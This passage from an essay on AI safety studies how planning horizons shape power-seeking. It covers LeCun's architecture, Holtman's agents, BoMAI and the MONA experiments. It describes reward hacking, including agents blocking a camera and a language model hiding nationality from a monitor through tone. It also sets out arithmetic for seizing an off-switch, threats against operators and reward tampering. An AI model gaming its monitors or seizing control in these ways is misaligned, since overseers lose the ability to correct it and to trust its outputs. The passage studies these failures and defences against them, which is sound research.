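Planning makes the problem worse because the planner searches for whatever scores best, including states that score well by mistake. The frozen network was trained on a limited set of videos and will misjudge some images unlike any of them. Byrnes imagines an agent that edits films of happy people and discovers that certain strange textures produce an enormous score. It then has a reason to stop anyone from turning the film off. The critic has a similar weakness because it has learned only from situations the agent has experienced. An agent that can invent new technology can consider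 plans unlike anything in that experience, and its search will tend to select those whose cost the critic badly underestimates. Making the intrinsic cost immutable doesn't help with either problem, since it also preserves the network's mistakes.

A short objective horizon would solve only part of this problem. If a robot's objective covered just the next few seconds, securing its power supply for next week would not reduce the cost it minimizes. The strange film would still be attractive, because it lowers that cost immediately.

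### Leventov's modified design

Roman Leventov (2023) replies with changes to the architecture in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*. He first questions whether conflicting drives are a defect. He points out that people are torn between selfish and social motives all the time, and that a perfectly obedient robot could be dangerous in the wrong hands.

He then proposes an "Altruism Controller", a module that tracks how much each kind of drive contributes to the agent's plans. Practical drives would normally dominate small movements, such as opening a cabinet to find a knife, while a plan for a whole day should depend more on whether people will be happy at the end of it. If a high-level plan depended unusually heavily on gaining power or resources, the controller would trigger replanning or have the configurator adjust the actor.

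To address the errors that a planner might exploit, Leventov suggests adding many more parts to the critic. Each would check whether a plan followed the discipline of a field as people practise it, such as ethics, physics or psychology. He concedes that people disagree about several of these fields and that he isn't sure a network could learn them from examples.

He also concedes that the design offers no guarantee, because the Altruism Controller could fail or the robot could tamper with it. He adds that a robot able to tamper with itself could also change the supposedly immutable intrinsic cost, which he regards as a separate unsolved problem. One commenter objected that even if a single person's opinions settled every disagreement about ethics and science, nobody could yet write the code. Leventov answered with a follow-up post, which he later summed up in the forum discussion *Yann LeCun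 on AGI and AI safety* as "nothing particularly convincing".

His controller would be most useful against open pursuit of power, since it could compare the sources of a plan's score. It would help less in the heroin example, where the plan scores well on the prosocial drive itself, so the controller would classify it as altruistic.

### LeCun's answers

LeCun's own answers to such worries are brief and more general. In the slides for both talks, he calls the fear of a robot takeover a projection of human nature onto machines and writes that intelligence doesn't go together with a desire to dominate, even in people. This doesn't address Byrnes's argument, in which the agent has no wish to dominate and seeks control only to help keep its battery charged.

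LeCun proposes aligning such systems by trial and error, with tests in sandboxes (closed environments that keep an agent away from the outside world). He also compares writing objectives to making laws, which people already do for companies and other entities more powerful than any individual. The comparison is fair, but it also supports Byrnes, since people and companies constantly find loopholes that legislators have to close. An immutable cost would prevent such repairs in an agent already in use, although its developers could release a corrected version. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that LeCun also compares AI to air travel, which careful engineering and regulation have made safe. Air travel became safe over the course of many accidents, so it is a good model for AI only if the early failures are small enough to learn from.

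In an interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun applied the same view to recent incidents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. He called the incidents "totally preventable", blamed badly designed sandboxes, and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". If so, his own design could fail in the same way, because an agent that can only accomplish its goals will still cause harm if the people who wrote the goals left something out. His main method for finding such omissions is also to test agents in sandboxes.

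LeCun's slides acknowledge some of the technical gaps, including how an agent could learn its cost modules and how to prevent bad plans where the world model is inaccurate. Byrnes says the safety case depends on similar points. The two disagree mostly about timing. LeCun expects engineers to solve these problems as they build, while Byrnes compares the project to creating a new intelligent species and wants the question of its motives settled first.

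### From Meta to AMI Labs

At Meta, LeCun called the research programme Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI, which he pronounces like the French word for "friend", according to a transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. Dina (2026) recounts in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that in November 2025 he told Mark Zuckerberg he was leaving after 12 years. His new company took the programme's name.

AMI Labs announced $1.03 billion in funding on March 10, 2026. Its *Official launch* (2026) lists five lead investors, including Cathay Innovation and Bezos Expeditions, and offices in Paris, New York, Montreal and Singapore. Sacra's *AMI Labs* values the company at about $4.5 billion after the investment. LeCun is executive chairman and Alex LeBrun is chief executive.

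On its website, AMI Labs promises systems that understand the real world, remember, plan, and are "controllable and safe". It intends to build world models that let an agent plan a task "subject to safety guardrails", which sounds more like a hard constraint than a cost. Its target markets include industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare, where it has a partnership with Nabla. It also promises to publish openly. In September 2026, its vice president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and wasn't discussing product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

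### What researchers have built

The world model is the most developed part of the 2022 design. LeCun proposed a *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), which predicts latent states instead of pixels. LeWorldModel and V-JEPA 2 are both JEPAs. LeCun wanted a model that could represent several possible futures, but *VJEPA* (2026) notes that the earlier JEPA planners it reviews all predict only one. It proposes a probabilistic version. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (June 2026) reported that new preprints from LeCun's circle showed current models to be brittle.

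The cost modules in these systems are far simpler than LeCun's. A typical planner measures only the distance between a predicted state and a goal state, with no terms for hunger or pain. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) finds that no current JEPA world model computes the curiosity-like term that would favour plans for the information they provide about the world. Byrnes's argument about drives therefore doesn't apply to these planners, and their good behaviour so far isn't evidence that an agent with the full set of drives would be safe.

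Researchers have begun to add something like the critic because it improves performance. Plain distance to the goal misleads a planner whenever the route involves a detour. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) addresses this by training the representation so that distance reflects the learned cost of reaching the goal from each state. Like a terminal value, this extends the objective horizon without changing the planning horizon.

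Engineers have also started to add guardrails. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) points out that if a small network is trained to detect danger from the predicted latent states, its warnings inherit errors from both the forecast and the network itself. The paper's system leaves its JEPA model unchanged and translates the predicted latent states into movements in physical space. A second network estimates from the current camera view which areas are unsafe. Before accepting a plan, the system compares the predicted movements with the unsafe areas, allowing for the likely size of the prediction error. This is a workable guardrail for collisions because engineers can measure where a collision occurs. Manipulating a person has no such location, so a guardrail against it would need the kind of learned judgment whose errors worry Byrnes.

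The configurator remains mostly a sketch. Researchers have run early experiments with hierarchical planning, but V-JEPA 2 still relied on people for its subgoals.

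## Why a short objective horizon might make an agent safer

TD-MPC2, MuZero and the agent LeCun proposed all have objectives that extend well past the steps they simulate, so the argument that a short objective makes an agent safer has to start from designs whose objectives end at a short horizon. Two such designs exist, only on paper, and neither limits what the agent may learn about the world.

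### Holtman's short-time-horizon agent

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes each agent with two diagrams, one of a *learning world* and one of a *planning world*. The learning world is the environment in which the agent acts. The agent records each state, the action it took and the state that followed, and a learning system turns these records into a world model. The planning world is a new simulation that the agent builds at every step, starting from the current state and using the world model to predict what would follow. The agent works out which policy would earn the most reward in the planning world, then takes that policy's first action in the learning world.

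Holtman deliberately makes the short-time-horizon agent's planning world inaccurate, whereas most designers would make it as accurate as they could. The planning world ends after $N$ steps, although the agent will go on acting indefinitely and its learning is not limited to $N$ steps.

The planning world also leaves out the agent's replanning. Holtman notes that one could train a second learning system to predict the agent's own choices, but none of the paper's agents uses one to plan. Leaving out replanning helps keep the objective short, as it does in ordinary MPC.

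Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, gives the arithmetic for a similar planner. In simplified notation, the value of a state with $n+1$ steps to go is

$$V^{[n+1]}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl(R(s, s') + \gamma V^{[n]}(s')\bigr), \qquad V^{[0]}(s) = 0.$$

The last equation sets the terminal value to zero.

Holtman claims three benefits for the short horizon. The agent will never start a plan to develop new capabilities if the plan takes more than $N$ steps to produce a net gain in reward, which makes its actions easier for overseers to interpret. The work-or-build agent with a three-step window, which never builds its tool, is a small example. The reward function is also easier to write, because a mistake about events that can happen only in the far future creates no immediate danger. And if people ever had to fight the agent,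 they could exploit its short horizon, for instance by preparing a move that takes effect after step $N$. The first benefit concerns single plans, and a series of short plans might still add up to a long one.

### BoMAI

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, use a locked door to bound the objective of an agent they call Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts by printing text on a screen, and at each step the operator types a reply and gives a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts at most $m$ steps. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and BoMAI gets no reward for the remaining steps.

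At step $j$ of episode $i$, BoMAI tries to maximize the expected value of

$$r_{(i,j)} + r_{(i,j+1)} + \dots + r_{(i,m-1)}.$$

The sum excludes rewards from later episodes, so the horizon is always the end of the current episode, not a sliding window. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until the episode is over. By then BoMAI has received all the reward it was trying to earn, so gaining power outside the room wouldn't increase that reward.

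BoMAI can still learn about the world far beyond the room. The operator leaves the room between episodes and then returns, so a model that predicts the operator well has to track events outside. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to become far better than people at earning reward. They suggest that, with enough medical data, it could learn how cancer responds to different treatments and propose groundbreaking research.

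The argument so far assumes that BoMAI's world model places the boundary where its designers do. BoMAI has to learn that model, and if nobody has ever tampered with the computer's memory, two different models could fit its experience equally well. In one, the reward is the number the operator enters, and in the other, it is whatever number a certain memory cell ends up holding. An agent that planned with the second model would have a reason to trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, they start a process that alters the cell.

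Cohen and colleagues deal with this by giving each candidate model a prior weight proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the amount of memory the model may use to compute events within an episode and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens should need less memory than one in which outside events affect the current reward, because the latter has to simulate the outside world during the episode. With $\beta = 0.5$, ten extra memory cells cut a model's prior weight about a thousandfold.

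They then prove that as $\beta$ approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI will eventually settle on safe models for good. A safe model here is one in which BoMAI's actions can't affect the current episode's rewards by way of the outside world. The proof needs three assumptions:

- The true environment is among the candidate models. To make this plausible, Cohen and colleagues let BoMAI consider an enormous range of models, which puts it far beyond any real computer.
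- Every sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind uses more memory than the true one. Their evidence is indirect: among successful agents on a public leaderboard, memory use rose with the size of the environment.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The theorem also holds only in the limit. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn early on that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to plan there. They also draw the more general lesson that a reassuring causal diagram doesn't guarantee that an agent in that situation will behave well.

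### The argument in four premises

Both designs rely on the same reasoning, which one can apply to any planner with a short objective:

1. The planner ranks plans only by outcomes within $N$ steps.
2. Outcomes after step $N$ therefore can't give the agent a reason to prefer one plan to another.
3. Gaining power or resisting correction pays off mostly after step $N$.
4. The planner is the only source of purposeful behaviour in the agent.

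If all four are true, the agent has little reason to seek power or resist correction, even if it can predict exactly how doing so would turn out.

A terminal value would break the premise that the agent ranks actions by near outcomes, but neither Holtman's agent nor BoMAI has one. In a real system, an engineer would also have to check where the planner's candidate actions come from, as Layeghi and colleagues' robot controller illustrates. This premise is the easiest of the four to verify because it concerns the scoring code and the training history of whatever feeds into it.

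An agent with a short planning horizon can still be motivated by distant outcomes if its score depends on a forecast of them. Suppose a company rewards an agent every evening according to that day's closing share price, and the agent plans one day ahead. The price reflects what investors expect the company to earn over many years, so the agent has a reason to sign a contract that pays off in ten years. It has an equally good reason to mislead investors about the contract, because the price rises as soon as they expect the profit, whether or not the profit ever comes. In this case, the distant future influences the agent only as far as investors can foresee it. If the designers instead used the agent's own world model to score each state by predicted profit in ten years, the agent would have a ten-year objective with a one-day planning horizon.

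**Slow returns on power.** Suppose an agent earns 1 per step from ordinary work. It could instead spend $k$ steps gaining control of its off-switch and its budget, earning nothing meanwhile, and then earn $g$ per step. Within $N$ steps, the takeover earns $g(N-k)$ and ordinary work earns $N$, so the takeover scores higher only if

$$N > \frac{gk}{g-1}.$$

If the takeover requires five steps and doubles the agent's income, the agent benefits only when $N$ is above 10. If it multiplies income by 1,000, the agent benefits as soon as $N$ reaches 6, but a five-step objective still rules it out. This protection weakens as $k$, the number of steps the takeover requires, gets smaller. If the agent needed only one step to double its income this way, it would do so whenever $N$ was above 2. A safe horizon therefore depends on how quickly the agent can gain power, and a more capable agent will probably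 be quicker.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, shows the same dependence in a small simulation. An agent on a four-by-four grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. Its designers want it to push in only one, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can push one box in front of the camera and then score with both. Agents that optimized over many steps learned to block the camera, and those with a short enough horizon did not. When the researchers changed the grid so that blocking the camera took two or three boxes, agents could optimize over more steps before they began to cheat. Farquhar and colleagues point out that designers in practice won't know how many steps a cheat takes and will have to guess conservatively.

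Some harmful plans bring reward almost at once, as in Byrnes's example of a film whose strange textures produce an enormous score. Within a single episode, BoMAI could earn reward by giving the operator an answer that is convincing but wrong. Cohen and colleagues think people can fix this by trial and error, for example by using the next episode to ask for the best argument against the last proposal. BoMAI could also threaten to cause damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward. They doubt that this would be very dangerous, because BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing.

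Holtman describes a similar case for an agent with an emergency stop button. The planning world leaves out the button's effect, so the agent gains nothing directly by stopping people from pressing it. But if the agent wants paperclips and could get more by threatening people until they help, it has an incentive to block access to the button first, because the threat then works better. A short horizon would remove this incentive only if the threat took more than $N$ steps to produce paperclips.

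The safety argument assumes that the planner is the agent's only source of goals. Holtman's agent and BoMAI satisfy this premise by definition, because their mathematical descriptions contain nothing else that could pursue a goal. A real agent may contain large neural networks with their own training history. Farquhar and colleagues warn that if developers give a language model a "character", it may pursue strategies that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. Whether a particular agent has goals outside its planner depends on how its developers trained its policies and modules, not on the choice of $N$.

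### Damage after the horizon

An agent that doesn't care what happens after step $N$ has no reason to seize power for later use. The drawback is that it also has no reason to prevent later damage, which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) calls "strategic blindness to long-term consequences".

Suppose a maintenance robot with a ten-step objective has to clean a pipe. A cheap solvent costs 1 but will make the pipe leak at step 40, at a cost of 500. A safe solvent costs 2. The robot uses the cheap one, even if its world model predicts the leak perfectly. Even a guardrail cost of a million for leaks wouldn't change the choice, because the leak lies outside the simulated steps. Around step 30, the leak will come within the robot's window and the robot will start trying to prevent it, but by then the metal may be too thin to save.

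An agent can also neglect maintenance because it plans as if its current goal will never change. Holtman's 2020 paper simulates such an agent running a car factory. It first builds petrol cars, and after its sixth action people switch its goal to electric cars. The machines that build electric cars will break at step 10 unless the agent stops for maintenance at step 3. Despite having a perfect model of its world, the agent skips the maintenance. It builds electric cars for three steps, then the machines break and it does nothing for the rest of the run. Holtman fixed this by adding a penalty of 10,000 for losing the ability to build electric cars, after which the agent did the maintenance on time.

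A designer could similarly protect the pipe by penalizing corrosion, which begins within ten steps, instead of the leak. This works only if someone already knows that corrosion will lead to a leak. A short-horizon agent therefore needs people, or some other system, to identify the near-term events that lead to distant harms so that its objective can penalize them.

### What the long-range model is for

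That translation is one reason to build a long-range model even if the planner never uses its later predictions. Overseers could use it to predict what a solvent does to a pipe over several years, then write a rule about corrosion. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a system that could answer such questions by estimating the probability that a statement about the world is true. Its training would never reward a prediction for the effects it has when people act on it, with the aim of giving the system no incentive to influence the outcome. The paper gives requirements and a conditional proof of safety but doesn't describe a finished system. Farquhar and colleagues used a small-scale version of long-range advice in their camera experiment. They calculated the long-run value of each position under the intended behaviour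 and used it to score single steps by a short-sighted agent.

The model could also check a plan for late harm before the agent carries it out. In the proposal by Bengio and colleagues, the predictor estimates how likely a specified harm is if the system acts and if it does nothing. It blocks the action if acting raises the log-odds of harm, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by more than a threshold. Suppose the risk of a leak is 1% if the robot does nothing and 3% if it uses the solvent. The difference in log-odds is about 1.12, so a threshold of 1 would block the solvent. If the solvent's risk were 2%, the difference would be 0.70 and the solvent would be allowed.

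This kind of check makes distant outcomes matter again, since a leak at step 40 can now change what the robot does. But it only removes options, and it compares each one with doing nothing, so the robot gains nothing by taking control of the building to prevent leaks that would have happened anyway. For the same reason, the check wouldn't make the factory agent do its maintenance. It could also create a new short-term incentive. If the planner's world model predicts that the checker will block some plans, the planner will favour plans that pass, including those whose harm the checker underestimates.

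Reuse across tasks is the most developed of these uses. Holtman's 2020 design has an input terminal through which people can upload a new reward function while the agent keeps its learned model of the world. In simulations, Sobal and colleagues reversed an agent's goal without retraining its model. But reuse requires a broad model more than a long-range one. Accurate forecasts a thousand steps ahead are useful only if some of the tasks, or some of the people supervising them, require them.

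### Leaving the foresight to an overseer

MONA, the method that gives Farquhar and colleagues' paper its title, stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It applies a short horizon to training instead of planning. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if high rewards follow later in the episode, so an agent can learn an early move whose only purpose is to make cheating possible. MONA strengthens an action only according to the score for that step,

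$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s, a) = r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a).$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is approval from an overseer, a person or a model, who judges how useful the step is likely to be without seeing what it leads to.

Approval plays the same role in this score as a terminal value does in a planner's. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the true long-run value under the best possible policy, the trained agent will be optimal, and that if it equals the long-run value under a human expert's policy, the agent will do at least as well as the expert. But a critic learns terminal values from rewards the agent actually received, including any it got by cheating, while an overseer approves only what looks useful in advance. The agent therefore learns long-range strategies that the overseer can understand.

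One of their experiments used made-up loan applications. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, summarized each application and then accepted or rejected it based only on that summary. The correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, and it matched the applicant's cash flow in 70% of cases. The model earned +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so it could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ without using nationality. A second model monitored the summaries and penalized any reference to nationality.

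Ordinary training produced an agent that scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. For an applicant who was a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described the finances favourably if she was Welsh but warned that she had very little money to spare if she was English. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the swap made little difference to its results. Both agents received the same rewards, and their training differed only in that MONA didn't pass the reward for the final decision back to the summary.

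The monitor itself contributed less than one might expect. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded references to nationality, and the ordinarily trained agent still hid them. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before the experiment. The result is therefore good evidence about the effect of a short training horizon but weaker evidence about the value of approval.

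In a further test, the agent went back to slanting its summaries when approval depended on real outcomes. The researchers gave each summary to a frozen model, let that model decide on the loan, and scored the summary by the decision instead of judging the summary itself. The agent was still optimizing a single step, but it slanted its summaries because the frozen model's decisions followed their tone. An overseer who relied on a forecast of the final score could cause the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a prediction market whose traders notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward, which leads the overseer to approve the summary.

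MONA offers no guarantee of safety, as its developers acknowledge. It does not prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as flattering a user or writing code that contains the expected answers to a test. An agent can also stumble on the first half of a longer cheat if that half scores well on its own, although the developers consider this much less dangerous than an agent that searches for such cheats. MONA also limits performance. Its developers doubt that it could have produced AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to expert players and turned out to be brilliant, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. For the systems of early 2025, they recommended better monitoring instead, and presented MONA as preparation for agents whose strategies people can no longer follow.

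Much depends on whether developers can produce good enough approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) returned to the grid with the camera, where the original data showed that an agent trained by a standard method cheated in 91.5% of episodes. With perfect approval, calculated from the intended behaviour, the agent never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced the perfect approval with a learned overseer, the best agent also never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. This agent was trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original.

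*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that short-sighted training removes the incentive to develop elaborate plans for exploiting a badly specified reward. But a naive version might produce agents that can't plan for the long term at all, which would rule out many of the things people want agents to do. The paper recommends using overseers' approval as a remedy and argues that this could work even for agents more capable than their overseers, since a programmer can often recognize a good test case without having thought of it. It accepts that a very powerful agent could still exploit the approval. It prefers short horizons to agents that settle for a good-enough action, which it expects to lose too much performance to be worth using. It calls for more experiments to find out whether short-sighted training can compete with ordinary training.

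## What repeated short-horizon planning adds up to

The safety case for a short horizon is about single plans, but an agent that uses MPC keeps replanning, so the path it follows over its lifetime may match none of its plans. Limiting what each plan can pursue therefore doesn't automatically limit what the agent does over thousands of steps.

### How close short plans come to the long-run optimum

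Control engineers usually care about the long run and plan over a short window only to save computation, so they have studied how much the short window costs them. Grüne (2016), in *Approximation properties of receding horizon optimal control*, surveys the results for planners without a terminal value. In the simplest case, the cost of a step is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Let $V_N(x)$ be the cost of the best $N$-step plan from state $x$, and $V_\infty(x)$ the lowest possible cost over an endless future. Suppose there is a number $B$ such that, in every state and for every $N$, $V_N(x)$ is at most $B$ times the lowest cost the agent could incur at the current step. Then the replanning agent's total cost over its lifetime is at most

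$$\frac{V_\infty(x)}{\alpha_N}, \qquad \alpha_N = 1 - \frac{(B-1)^N}{B^{N-1} - (B-1)^{N-1}},$$

as long as $\alpha_N$ is positive. With $B = 5$, the guarantee starts at $N = 9$, where the agent might still pay about five times the optimum. At $N = 15$ it pays at most 23% too much, and at $N = 20$ at most 6%.

The guarantee works because the remaining cost must fall quickly along a good plan. If the total cost from each step onward is at most five times the cost of that step, the remaining total shrinks by at least a fifth with each step. After 20 steps, at most about 1% of the original total remains, so a planner that looks only that far ahead overlooks little.

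A short window is therefore enough when the agent can lower its cost steadily from the start, as the cart did with its two-step plans. In Grüne's harder example, the controller has to steer a large population of randomly moving particles into a target distribution, and it succeeds with $N = 2$, the shortest window that leaves it any choice. *On the Computational Consequences of Cost Function Design in Nonlinear Optimal Control* (2022) similarly ties the window a controller needs to how fast the best possible controller could drive the immediate cost to zero.

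Such guarantees tend to be conservative. In *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints*, Pannek and Worthmann (2011) describe a planner that looks three steps ahead and quickly brings a system to its target in a typical run, even though the standard test fails from some starting points. The test succeeds from every starting point if the planner looks four steps ahead, or if it looks three steps ahead and progress is measured over two moves instead of one.

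*Perturbation-based Regret Analysis of Predictive Control in Linear Time Varying Systems* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result for systems that change over time. It bounds *regret*, which is how much worse the agent does on its objective than a planner that knew the whole future. Over $T$ steps with a window of $k$, regret is at most on the order of $\lambda^k T$, where $\lambda$ is a constant below 1. If $\lambda$ is 0.8, a run ten times as long needs only about ten more steps in the window to keep the same bound. In these systems, a change at one point in an optimal plan has exponentially less effect on steps further away, so what lies beyond the window barely affects the first action, the only one the agent carries out from each plan.

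This result holds only if the dynamics are linear, the costs are smooth and bowl-shaped, and the forecasts within the window are exact. The agent must also be able to steer the system from any state to any other in a limited number of steps, without constraints on states or actions. In the experiments of *Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control* (2025), the error at each step fell exponentially as the window grew, but levelled off when the forecasts were imperfect.

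For objectives with no target to settle at, Grüne relies on the *turnpike property*, meaning that optimal plans of any length spend all but a limited number of steps near one best steady state. In one of his examples, an economy with capital $x$ produces $5x^{0.34}$, and at each step the planner decides how much to consume and how much to keep as capital. Nothing after the planning window counts toward the objective, so every plan ends by running capital down to the permitted minimum of 0.1.

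Each plan would collapse the economy within a few steps if the agent followed it to the end, but the agent replans before then, and its capital settles near 2.23, the best long-run level. A three-step planner settles at about 2.0 and a six-step planner at about 2.22. The small losses at each step add up, so the total shortfall can grow with running time even though the average loss stays low.

An agent with a short-horizon objective can still act far-sightedly. Under these conditions, an observer who saw only its actions would have trouble telling it from an agent whose objective covered the whole future.

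### When the route needs a detour

Short plans fail when the agent has to move away from its goal before it can approach it. Suppose an agent on a grid stands three squares to the left of its target with a wall in between, and the only gap in the wall is two squares up. The cost after each step is the number of steps the agent would need to reach the target if the wall weren't there. Standing still costs 3 per step. The route through the gap takes seven steps, with costs of 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, or 19 in total.

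Standing still for seven steps adds up to a penalty of 21, which is more than the penalty for setting off, so a seven-step planner sets off. Over six steps, setting off gives a penalty of 19 and standing still gives 18, so a six-step planner stays where it is. It makes the same comparison at every later step and never moves. Without the wall, even a one-step planner would reach a target 1,000 squares away, so distance alone doesn't cause the failure. Robot arms have a similar problem when they must first reach away from their destination.

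A longer window solves this puzzle, but Hutter points out that for any horizon, some task needs a longer one. Five steps are enough for tic-tac-toe but far too few for chess. For safety, designers sometimes want the agent to get stuck, because seizing control of an off-switch is the same kind of detour.

### An agent that only builds

The work-or-build agent with a three-step window never built its tool, because the tool's benefits came too slowly. An investment with quicker benefits has the opposite effect. Suppose an agent with productivity $p$ plans three steps ahead and has no terminal value. At each step it either works, which earns $p$, or builds, which earns nothing and doubles $p$.

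| Plan | Earnings at each step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Work, work, work | $p$, $p$, $p$ | $3p$ |
| Work, work, build | $p$, $p$, 0 | $2p$ |
| Work, build, work | $p$, 0, $2p$ | $3p$ |
| Work, build, build | $p$, 0, 0 | $p$ |
| Build, work, work | 0, $2p$, $2p$ | $4p$ |
| Build, work, build | 0, $2p$, 0 | $2p$ |
| Build, build, work | 0, 0, $4p$ | $4p$ |
| Build, build, build | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The two best plans both start by building, so the agent builds. Its productivity doubles to $2p$ and its window moves forward one step. It now faces the same eight plans with every total doubled, so it builds again, and it keeps building forever. After 30 steps its productivity has risen more than a billionfold and it has earned nothing.

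With a fixed deadline three steps away, the agent also builds first. It then earns $4p$ over the remaining two steps, either by working twice or by building once more and then working. Either way, it works at the last step and then stops.

The sliding-window agent's capability grows without limit, even though none of its plans pursues a reward more than three steps away. Its behavior is consistent with Holtman's claim that a short-horizon agent makes no long-term investments, because each build would recover the reward given up for it within the window if the agent then worked.

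This doesn't mean the agent has acquired a long-run goal. It would stop building once building no longer gave a net gain within three steps, and it wouldn't give up anything now to protect capacity it could use only at step 50. But the growth undermines the protection the short window was supposed to give. Suppose taking over its own off-switch requires $1{,}000p$ of work. At first this would take 1,000 steps, far outside the window, but after ten builds it would take one.

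### Why the agent never gets to work

The agent keeps abandoning the later part of its plan. Suppose it plans to build once and then work twice. After the first build, a fourth step has entered the planning window, so a second build would have time to pay off, and the agent builds again instead of working. The same time inconsistency made Lattimore and Hutter's agent wait forever for a better prize.

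Lengthening the planning window doesn't always help. Müller and Grüne's *Economic model predictive control without terminal constraints* gives an example, illustrated here with concrete numbers. An agent waits at a depot at a cost of 1 per step. Leaving also costs 1 and puts the agent on a circuit whose two legs cost 0.8 and then 1.1, an average of 0.95 per step. When the agent plans three steps ahead, leaving now costs 1 + 0.8 + 1.1 = 2.9, while waiting one step and then leaving costs 1 + 1 + 0.8 = 2.8. The agent therefore waits, and because it finds the same two totals each time it replans, it never leaves.

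The same thing happens with any window that has an odd number of steps, including 1,001, because delaying by one step always makes the plan end on the lower-cost leg. With an even window, the agent leaves at once. Müller and Grüne give a second example in which even windows fail and odd ones work. In both examples, the agent leaves if it carries out two steps of each plan before replanning.

*A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021) recounts two ways of dealing with time inconsistency that the economist Robert Strotz described in 1955. One is to commit to a plan and carry it out. If the doubling agent completes all three steps before it replans, it earns $4p$ in the first round. But it starts the next round with a productivity of $2p$ or $4p$, so its capability still at least doubles every three steps. This version may be more worrying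 in practice, because a developer would soon notice an agent that never worked but might be pleased with one whose earnings doubled every round.

Strotz's other response is to choose a plan that the agent's later selves will have no reason to abandon. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each time step as a separate player in a game and prove, under conditions that limit distant rewards, that at least one stable arrangement exists. There can be several. Their prize example has two, one that collects 1/2 at the first step and one that collects 2/3 at the second. For the doubling agent, one stable arrangement is to build twice, work once and repeat, because changing the action at any single step would not raise earnings within that step's window. The agent now gets some work done, but its productivity quadruples every three steps.

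It isn't clear how often such inconsistency causes trouble in practice. Lattimore and Hutter observe that serious cases seem rare among game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth, presumably because few games have rewards of this kind. Agents with hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight of a reward drops steeply over short delays and more slowly over long ones, provide some evidence of a moderate loss of performance. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) reports a median improvement of 8% on Atari games for an agent that corrects for the resulting inconsistency.

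### What would stop the growth

Unlimited growth requires an investment that repays its cost within the window and continues to do so however often the agent repeats it. Suppose one step of building raises productivity from $p$ to $p + d$. Building once and then working for the rest of an $N$-step window earns $(p+d)(N-1)$, while working throughout earns $pN$. Building therefore pays only if

$$\frac{d}{p} > \frac{1}{N-1}.$$

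An agent that looks three steps ahead keeps building only if each build raises its productivity by more than 50%. For an agent that looks 101 steps ahead, the gain must be more than 1%. Doubling always passes this test. If each build instead added a fixed amount $d$, an agent that looks $N$ steps ahead would stop building once its productivity reached $(N-1)d$. A limited site or a shortage of materials can end growth this way, but investments that compound may not reach such a limit for a long time.

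A designer could shorten the window until the agent gains nothing by building, but this would also rule out useful preparation. A fixed deadline allows some building and then ends it, but each extra step before the deadline doubles what the agent can achieve. With 20 steps, its best plan yields more than 500,000 times $p$. Growth also resumes if people start a new three-step episode and let the agent keep what it built in the last one, so they would have to reset its productivity as well as its clock.

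Holtman proposes an automatic stop after a set number of steps. As with his emergency stop button, the agent plans as if the stop didn't exist, so it doesn't prepare for being stopped. A doubling agent with a three-step window and an automatic stop after step 20 would build at every step, so it would earn nothing even though its productivity had grown a millionfold.

Holtman measures an agent's power by the expected value of its best plan, and another of his mechanisms stops the agent when that value exceeds a limit. If the limit were $100p$, the mechanism would stop the doubling agent after five builds, when its best plan would be worth $128p$.

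A cap on resources would make the same agent useful. If its productivity can't rise above $8p$, it builds three times and then works at every step after that, because another build would gain it nothing. This works only if the agent can't raise the cap. If one step could double both the cap and the agent's productivity, the planner would treat that step as another build.

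## How planning horizon affects performance

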